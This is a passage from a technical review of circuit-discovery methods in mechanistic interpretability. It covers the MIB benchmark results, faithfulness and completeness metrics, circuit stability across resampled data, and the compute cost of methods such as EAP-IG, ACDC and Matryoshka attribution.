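
An earlier study, by Liu and colleagues in 2019, went further and found that a pruned network could do as well when retrained from random weights as when fine-tuned. If so, only the number of neurons left in each layer matters, not which ones they are. But Ye and colleagues found that for small mobile networks, fine-tuning beat retraining from random weights by 0.8 to 2.6 percentage points.

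### What carries over to circuits

Pruning results measured after retraining apply least to circuit search. A circuit has to explain the model as it is, and retraining would change that model, so a circuit search cannot use retraining to repair a bad selection. The fairest comparisons are therefore with pruning experiments that leave the remaining weights unchanged, such as the first set of results from Yu and colleagues and the block-removal experiments.

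Those experiments suggest that separate scores become less reliable as more of the network is removed. Circuit searches often remove more than 95% of the edges, a much larger share than the share of blocks removed in any of these experiments. The comparison is imperfect because patching may disturb the model less than deletion does.

Remeasuring the importance of the remaining components after removing some seems likely to help find circuits too. ACDC and Edge Pruning already do this. EAP could do it in stages, and with 15 stages it would need about 45 model runs instead of three, still far fewer than ACDC needs. But a stage that removed both inputs of an OR gate together would still lose the gate's function.

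Swapping could correct some of these mistakes, because it lets a search restore what it removed. Swapping is practical for attention heads but probably not for edges. EvoPress sets the number of rounds to $k(n-k)/1.5$, or about 2,000 for choosing 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. Choosing 1,000 of its 32,923 edges would take about 21 million rounds. A search over edges would therefore need to start from a good circuit and use attribution scores to decide which swaps to try.

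## What circuit benchmarks show about quality and cost

Papers that introduce a circuit method usually test it on their own prompts, models and metric, so it is hard to tell how much the method itself matters. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), by Mueller and colleagues, holds all three fixed. It is better suited to comparing ways of scoring edges than ways of searching for circuits, because most entries select edges in much the same way, by taking the top-ranked ones.

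### Tasks, models and circuit sizes

MIB's circuit track has four tasks: IOI, two-digit addition and subtraction, the MCQA colour questions, and the ARC science questions, which are split into easy and hard sets. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Mueller and colleagues pair each model only with tasks it does reasonably well, which leaves 12 combinations. GPT-2 small, for example, gets 6% of the MCQA questions right and is tested only on IOI.

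Every prompt has a fixed corrupted version. In the multiple-choice tasks, this version changes the letters or the order of the options but keeps the same question. A circuit for ARC therefore probably has more to do with picking the right letter than with scientific knowledge.

Researchers submit either one circuit for each size below 100% or one score per edge. Final results come from private test sets, which makes it harder to tune a method to the test data. Some are small, though. Arad and colleagues list 50 private prompts for MCQA, compared with 1,000 for IOI.

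A random ranking scores about 0.25 on CPR and 0.75 on CMD. Its circuits recover almost nothing until they contain the whole model, but the trapezoidal rule interpolates linearly from 0 at half the edges to 1 at all of them, which adds a triangle of area 0.25 under the curve.

### Attribution, exact patching and learned masks

The learned-mask baseline in MIB is uniform gradient sampling (UGS), which trains a mask over the edges to preserve the model's behaviour while keeping few edges. UGS and exact edge patching have results for only three model-task pairs: GPT-2 small on IOI, and Qwen-2.5 on IOI and MCQA. The table gives averages for those three pairs and for the full set, with addition and subtraction counted as one task. The CPR figures for UGS come from Arora and colleagues.

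| Method | CPR, three cases | CMD, three cases | CPR, all | CMD, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact edge patching | 1.45 | 0.29 | – | – |
| EAP | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 1.55 | 0.04 | 1.56 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG, blended activations | 1.41 | 0.03 | 1.30 | 0.09 |
| UGS | 1.01 | 0.09 | – | – |
| Integrated gradients on whole nodes | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.32 |

EAP-IG with blended inputs did best overall. Its average CPR was two-thirds higher than plain EAP's, but its CMD was almost the same. UGS had a CPR close to 1 because it trains circuits to match the model rather than outperform it. Selecting whole nodes did badly because it uses up the edge budget quickly. On ARC in Llama, it had a CPR of 0.26, about the same as a random ranking.

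The type of patching mattered as much as most differences between methods. When Mueller and colleagues computed EAP scores with average activations instead of activations from the corrupted prompt, the average CMD worsened from 0.08 to 0.19. Using the same type of patching as the benchmark helped, as with Isolating Path Effects.

### The 2025 shared task and later results

The BlackboxNLP 2025 workshop ran a competition on MIB. Three teams entered eight circuit methods, and Arad and colleagues found no clear winner. The ensemble by Mondorf and colleagues had the best CPR. The integer programming entry did especially well on CMD. Isolating Path Effects was competitive only on IOI in GPT-2 small.

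The improvements over the best baseline were modest. The ensemble covered three combinations and raised CPR by 6% for GPT-2 small on IOI, 15% for Qwen-2.5 on IOI and 3% for Qwen-2.5 on MCQA. No entry improved CMD by more than 0.01 on any combination, though CMD was already close to zero on several. The integer programming entry had one poor result, a CMD of 0.45 for Llama on MCQA, compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG.

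By September 2026, the lead at the top of the leaderboard was much larger, with Matryoshka attribution beating the runner-up by 46% to 343% on each combination. Most of that lead comes from overshooting the full model, so it depends heavily on using CPR as the metric.

### How the metric can decide the winner

In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues compare two faithfulness curves for Qwen3-1.7B on subject-verb agreement. One starts to rise with the smallest circuits, while the other stays at zero until the circuit contains about 1% of the components, then rises above 1. The second curve scores better on CPR (1.01 to 0.94) and slightly better on CMD (0.95 to 0.94 when written as 1 − CMD).

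Their circuit recognition score (CRS), which they also used to evaluate JuntaLearner, prefers the early curve, by 0.76 to 0.59. For a curve $h$ measured at sizes $\ell_1 < \dots < \ell_J$, it is

$$\text{CRS} = \frac{\sum_j w_j \min(1, h(\ell_j))}{\sum_j w_j},$$

where $w_j$ is the spacing between neighbouring sizes on a logarithmic scale. The cap at 1 removes any credit for overshooting. The weights also change which circuits matter. At MIB's ten sizes, the four smallest circuits carry about 39% of the weight in CRS, compared with 1.4% in CPR.

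Arora and colleagues identified the same problems with CPR and proposed compactness as a second metric. At each circuit size, they measure the share of cases in which the circuit gives the right answer a higher logit than the answer to the corrupted prompt. They average these shares on a logarithmic scale. The table shows results for edge circuits on MIB's validation data, averaged over all 12 combinations.

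| Method | CPR | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 1.56 | 0.93 |
| Edge Pruning, trained at one size | 2.53 | 0.56 |
| Matryoshka attribution, default | 6.59 | 0.83 |
| Matryoshka attribution, plain gradient descent | 6.36 | 0.93 |
| Matryoshka attribution, more training on small circuits | 6.29 | 0.92 |
| Matryoshka attribution, both changes | 5.89 | 0.94 |

EAP-IG has less than a quarter of the default Matryoshka method's CPR, but its small circuits choose the right answer more often. Edge Pruning has a higher CPR than EAP-IG but does far worse on compactness, at least when a single mask provides the ranking for every circuit size. Matryoshka attribution roughly matches EAP-IG on compactness when it trains with plain gradient descent, gives more weight to small circuits, or does both, but each option lowers its CPR.

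A method can also find useful small circuits but overshoot at larger sizes. On MIB, with circuits made of nodes, Matryoshka attribution had a much worse CMD than JuntaLearner but beat it on CRS for faithfulness, because its curve rose earlier. For someone who wants a small circuit to study, CRS or compactness is more relevant than CPR or CMD.

### Benchmarks with a known answer

Another way to test a method is to build a model whose circuit is known in advance. Tracr's compiled programs are one example, though most have no interactions between components. InterpBench trains models to implement known circuits, and Mueller and colleagues used the same idea to train one for IOI.

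Each method's score is its ROC-AUC, here the probability that an edge in the circuit ranks above one outside it. The table compares these scores with the average CMD on ordinary trained models.

| Method | ROC-AUC, known circuit | CMD, trained models |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, blended activations | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| EAP, average activations | 0.78 | 0.19 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 0.71 | 0.07 |
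| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Random | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | – |

Information flow routes, a method that scores edges by similarity, tied with the best overall method on the known circuit, but its results on trained models were close to random. A method's result on one known circuit is therefore weak evidence of how well it will do elsewhere.

Exact patching's ROC-AUC of 0.28 is odd. Mueller and colleagues suggest that it scored poorly because it used fewer examples, but the noise from a smaller sample should push ROC-AUC towards 0.5, not below it. Reversing the ranking would have scored 0.72, so there was probably a systematic error, perhaps in how the ranking handled the signs of the scores.

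ROC-AUC can also be high when the resulting circuit would be useless. Suppose 20 of 1,000 edges belong to the correct circuit, and 49 other edges rank above all of them. The ROC-AUC is 931/980 = 0.95, but a circuit made of the top 20 edges contains none of the correct ones.

When a model is built with a known circuit, we can check a search method without relying on faithfulness. If the method gives high scores to edges that the model was built not to use, it is wrong, however faithful its circuit looks. Disagreement with the manual IOI circuit in GPT-2 small is harder to interpret, because nobody built that circuit into the model and another one may work equally well.

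### Why faithfulness can't reveal a missing backup

A faithfulness test patches everything outside the circuit, including any backup components. As long as the primary component works, the test does not detect that the circuit is missing its backup.

Necessity tests do the opposite. They patch the circuit and leave everything else running, so a backup outside the circuit can take over. The kill score from the JuntaLearner experiments is one such test:

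$$\text{Kill}(C) = \frac{Y_\varnothing - Y_C}{Y_\varnothing - Y_G},$$

where $Y_S$ is the model's logit difference when the components in $S$ are patched and $G$ contains every component that the test can patch.

Completeness, as Wang and colleagues defined it for IOI, is stricter. For any subset $K$ of the circuit, removing $K$ should have the same result in the circuit as in the full model:

$$\text{Incompleteness}(K) = |F(C \setminus K) - F(G \setminus K)|,$$

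where $F(S)$ is the logit difference when everything outside $S$ is patched. With $K$ empty, this just compares the circuit with the model.

The next table applies the three tests to an OR gate with inputs A and B. In the second network, A and B both depend on an earlier component, S.

| Network | Circuit | Faithfulness | Kill | Largest incompleteness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
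| A or B | A, B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| S feeds A and B | S, A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| S feeds A and B | S, A, B | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Faithfulness is perfect in every row, whether or not the circuit includes B. The kill score detects the missing backup in the first network but not in the second, because patching S there also disables B. Only the completeness test detects it in the second network, because removing A stops the circuit from working while the full model still works through B. This could easily happen on IOI, where the name movers and their backups both depend on the S-inhibition heads.

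Completeness is hard to test because it involves every subset of a circuit, and a circuit of 26 heads has 67 million. Researchers therefore have to sample subsets or choose likely ones, such as all the heads with one role. MIB does not score necessity or completeness.

Necessity tests can also mislead, because patching a component that many tasks share does a lot of damage but reveals little about any one of them. On Qwen3, EAP-IG ranked by signed score matched the strongest methods on kill for four of five tasks. But for three tasks, its circuits damaged the other tasks, on average, at least as much as the target task. The top heads it chose for different tasks had an average overlap of 0.28, compared with 0.12 for exact patching of single heads.

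*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) defines a circuit as necessary and sufficient for its task. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite earlier work in which published circuits often failed strict tests of these properties.

### How much circuits vary

A circuit is estimated from a sample of prompts, so a different sample can give a different circuit. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* tests this on IOI, subject-verb agreement and the greater-than task, in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The researchers resampled the data 100 times, paraphrased the prompts where the task allowed it, changed the corruption, and varied how they computed and combined the scores.

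The instability starts with exact patching, whose score for a single edge varies widely between prompts for the same task. Gradient estimates add further error. Selecting edges by a cut-off makes the effect larger, because a tiny change can swap two edges with nearly equal scores on either side of it. Nearly every change to the data or the method led to substantially different circuits. No method was consistently more stable than the others when several settings varied at once on the greater-than task.

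Circuits with different edges can still implement the same mechanism. For example, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the circuits for copying common and rare words were largely interchangeable. The circuits for rare words were larger, but in every model above 70 million parameters, the edges shared by most of the word-frequency groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they also trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed by ablation that the rules used different components. The same procedure then found circuits that differed in both structure and function. For the copying task, the tests could reliably detect a circuit's accuracy advantage on its own word group only if that advantage was at least 0.013 to 0.026, so smaller differences could still exist.

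Changing a prompt's form has a bigger effect than changing its words. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares circuits for 136 pairs of prompt variants, with both variants in each pair from the same task. In 86 pairs, the circuit for one variant worked on the other, but not the other way round. Some IOI variants appeared to use separate mechanisms in all three models tested, while none of the arithmetic variants did.

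Overlap between circuits was a poor guide to whether they would transfer. The median overlap was 0.45 for pairs that transferred in neither direction, 0.55 for those that transferred in one, and 0.54 for those that transferred in both. Repeated ACDC runs on the copying task could also produce circuits that overlapped very little but were still interchangeable. Neither study supports using overlap in place of testing each circuit on the other's prompts.

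*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) also gives a mathematical reason to expect several good circuits. It proves that, under its assumptions, circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same task. The idea is that the number of possible circuits grows much faster than the number of meaningfully different outputs. For example, if 30 edges each add between 0 and 1 to a logit, their subsets number about a billion and have totals between 0 and 30, so at least two totals must be within 0.00000003 of each other. If the answer's logit exceeds the next highest by more than that, both subsets will lead to the same answer.

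A proof that alternative circuits exist does not show how common they are among small circuits. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests this in pretrained models from three families by trying every subset of the small groups of neurons that an analysis would report. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

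### Do methods differ by more than this?

Some differences on MIB are too large to be noise. Arora and colleagues trained the node version of Matryoshka attribution with three random seeds, and its average CPR had a standard deviation of 0.04. It beat EAP-IG and other standard attribution baselines by 0.7 to 1.6. The edge version beat EAP-IG on all 12 combinations, by an average of 4.9.

Results for one task are less reliable. For Llama on the hard part of ARC, the reported run had a CPR of 2.99, but the mean over three seeds was 2.50. The difference of 0.49 is larger than the method's average lead of 0.21 over masks trained separately at several sizes.

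Other rankings depend on much smaller gaps. MIB and shared-task entries often differ by 0.01 in CMD, and the published tables have no error bars. JuntaLearner also beat exact patching by 0.01 on the kill score. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ran more seeds when the first five left a comparison undecided, and they note that the evidence is weaker for any comparison settled this way.

There is less evidence about the choice of search. Integer programming and greedy selection usually differed by a few per cent when given the same scores, and which did better could change between the validation and test data. No published experiment appears to run greedy, beam and exact searches on many resampled datasets and compare their differences with the variation between samples. Such an experiment would need to measure faithfulness as well as overlap, since circuits can change a lot without performing differently.

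### What quality costs

MIB doesn't record running times, so the number of model passes is the best available measure across many methods. The table shows Arora and colleagues' results for whole nodes on MIB's validation data. Expected gradients is a variant of integrated gradients that takes the gradient at one random point per prompt instead of several fixed ones.

| Method | Passes per combination | CPR | Compactness |
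|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 100–1,000 backward | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Integrated gradients, 5 steps | 500–5,000 backward | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 1,000–10,000 backward | 1.30 | 0.47 |
| Expected gradients | 100–1,000 backward | 1.31 | 0.46 |
| Exact noising | 63,000–144,000 forward | 1.15 | 0.41 |
| Exact denoising | 63,000–144,000 forward | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 500 backward | 2.06 | 0.48 |

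Exact patching took the most passes but did not give the best circuits. Exact denoising did about as badly as a random ranking, even though its scores contain no approximation error. One likely reason is the AND pattern, in which restoring one component alone has no effect.

Expected gradients matched ten-step integrated gradients with a tenth of the passes. Going from five steps to ten helped a lot for nodes, but for edges it raised CPR only from 1.56 to 1.61. Hanna and colleagues had also found earlier that extra steps make little difference to edge circuits.

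Exact patching takes much more compute for edges. Llama-3.1 8B has 1.6 million edges, so patching each one on 100 prompts would take 160 million runs. UGS runs out of memory on the larger models, so MIB has no UGS results for Gemma or Llama. Mueller and colleagues note that EAP-IG takes longer with blended activations than with blended inputs, because the activations version repeats its steps for every layer.

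The time and memory needed for a pass vary by method. For example, Edge Pruning needs extra memory, and a backward pass takes longer than a forward one. Researchers have timed only small groups of methods on the same hardware, as when Bhaskar and colleagues compared ACDC, EAP and Edge Pruning on an H100. No published comparison appears to measure time and peak memory for one-shot, sequential, beam, integer-programming and mask-based searches on the same machine.

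Checking whether a circuit is stable multiplies these running times. At the speeds Bhaskar and colleagues measured on 200 IOI prompts, repeating the search on 100 resampled datasets would take about 35 minutes with EAP and about 22 days with ACDC.
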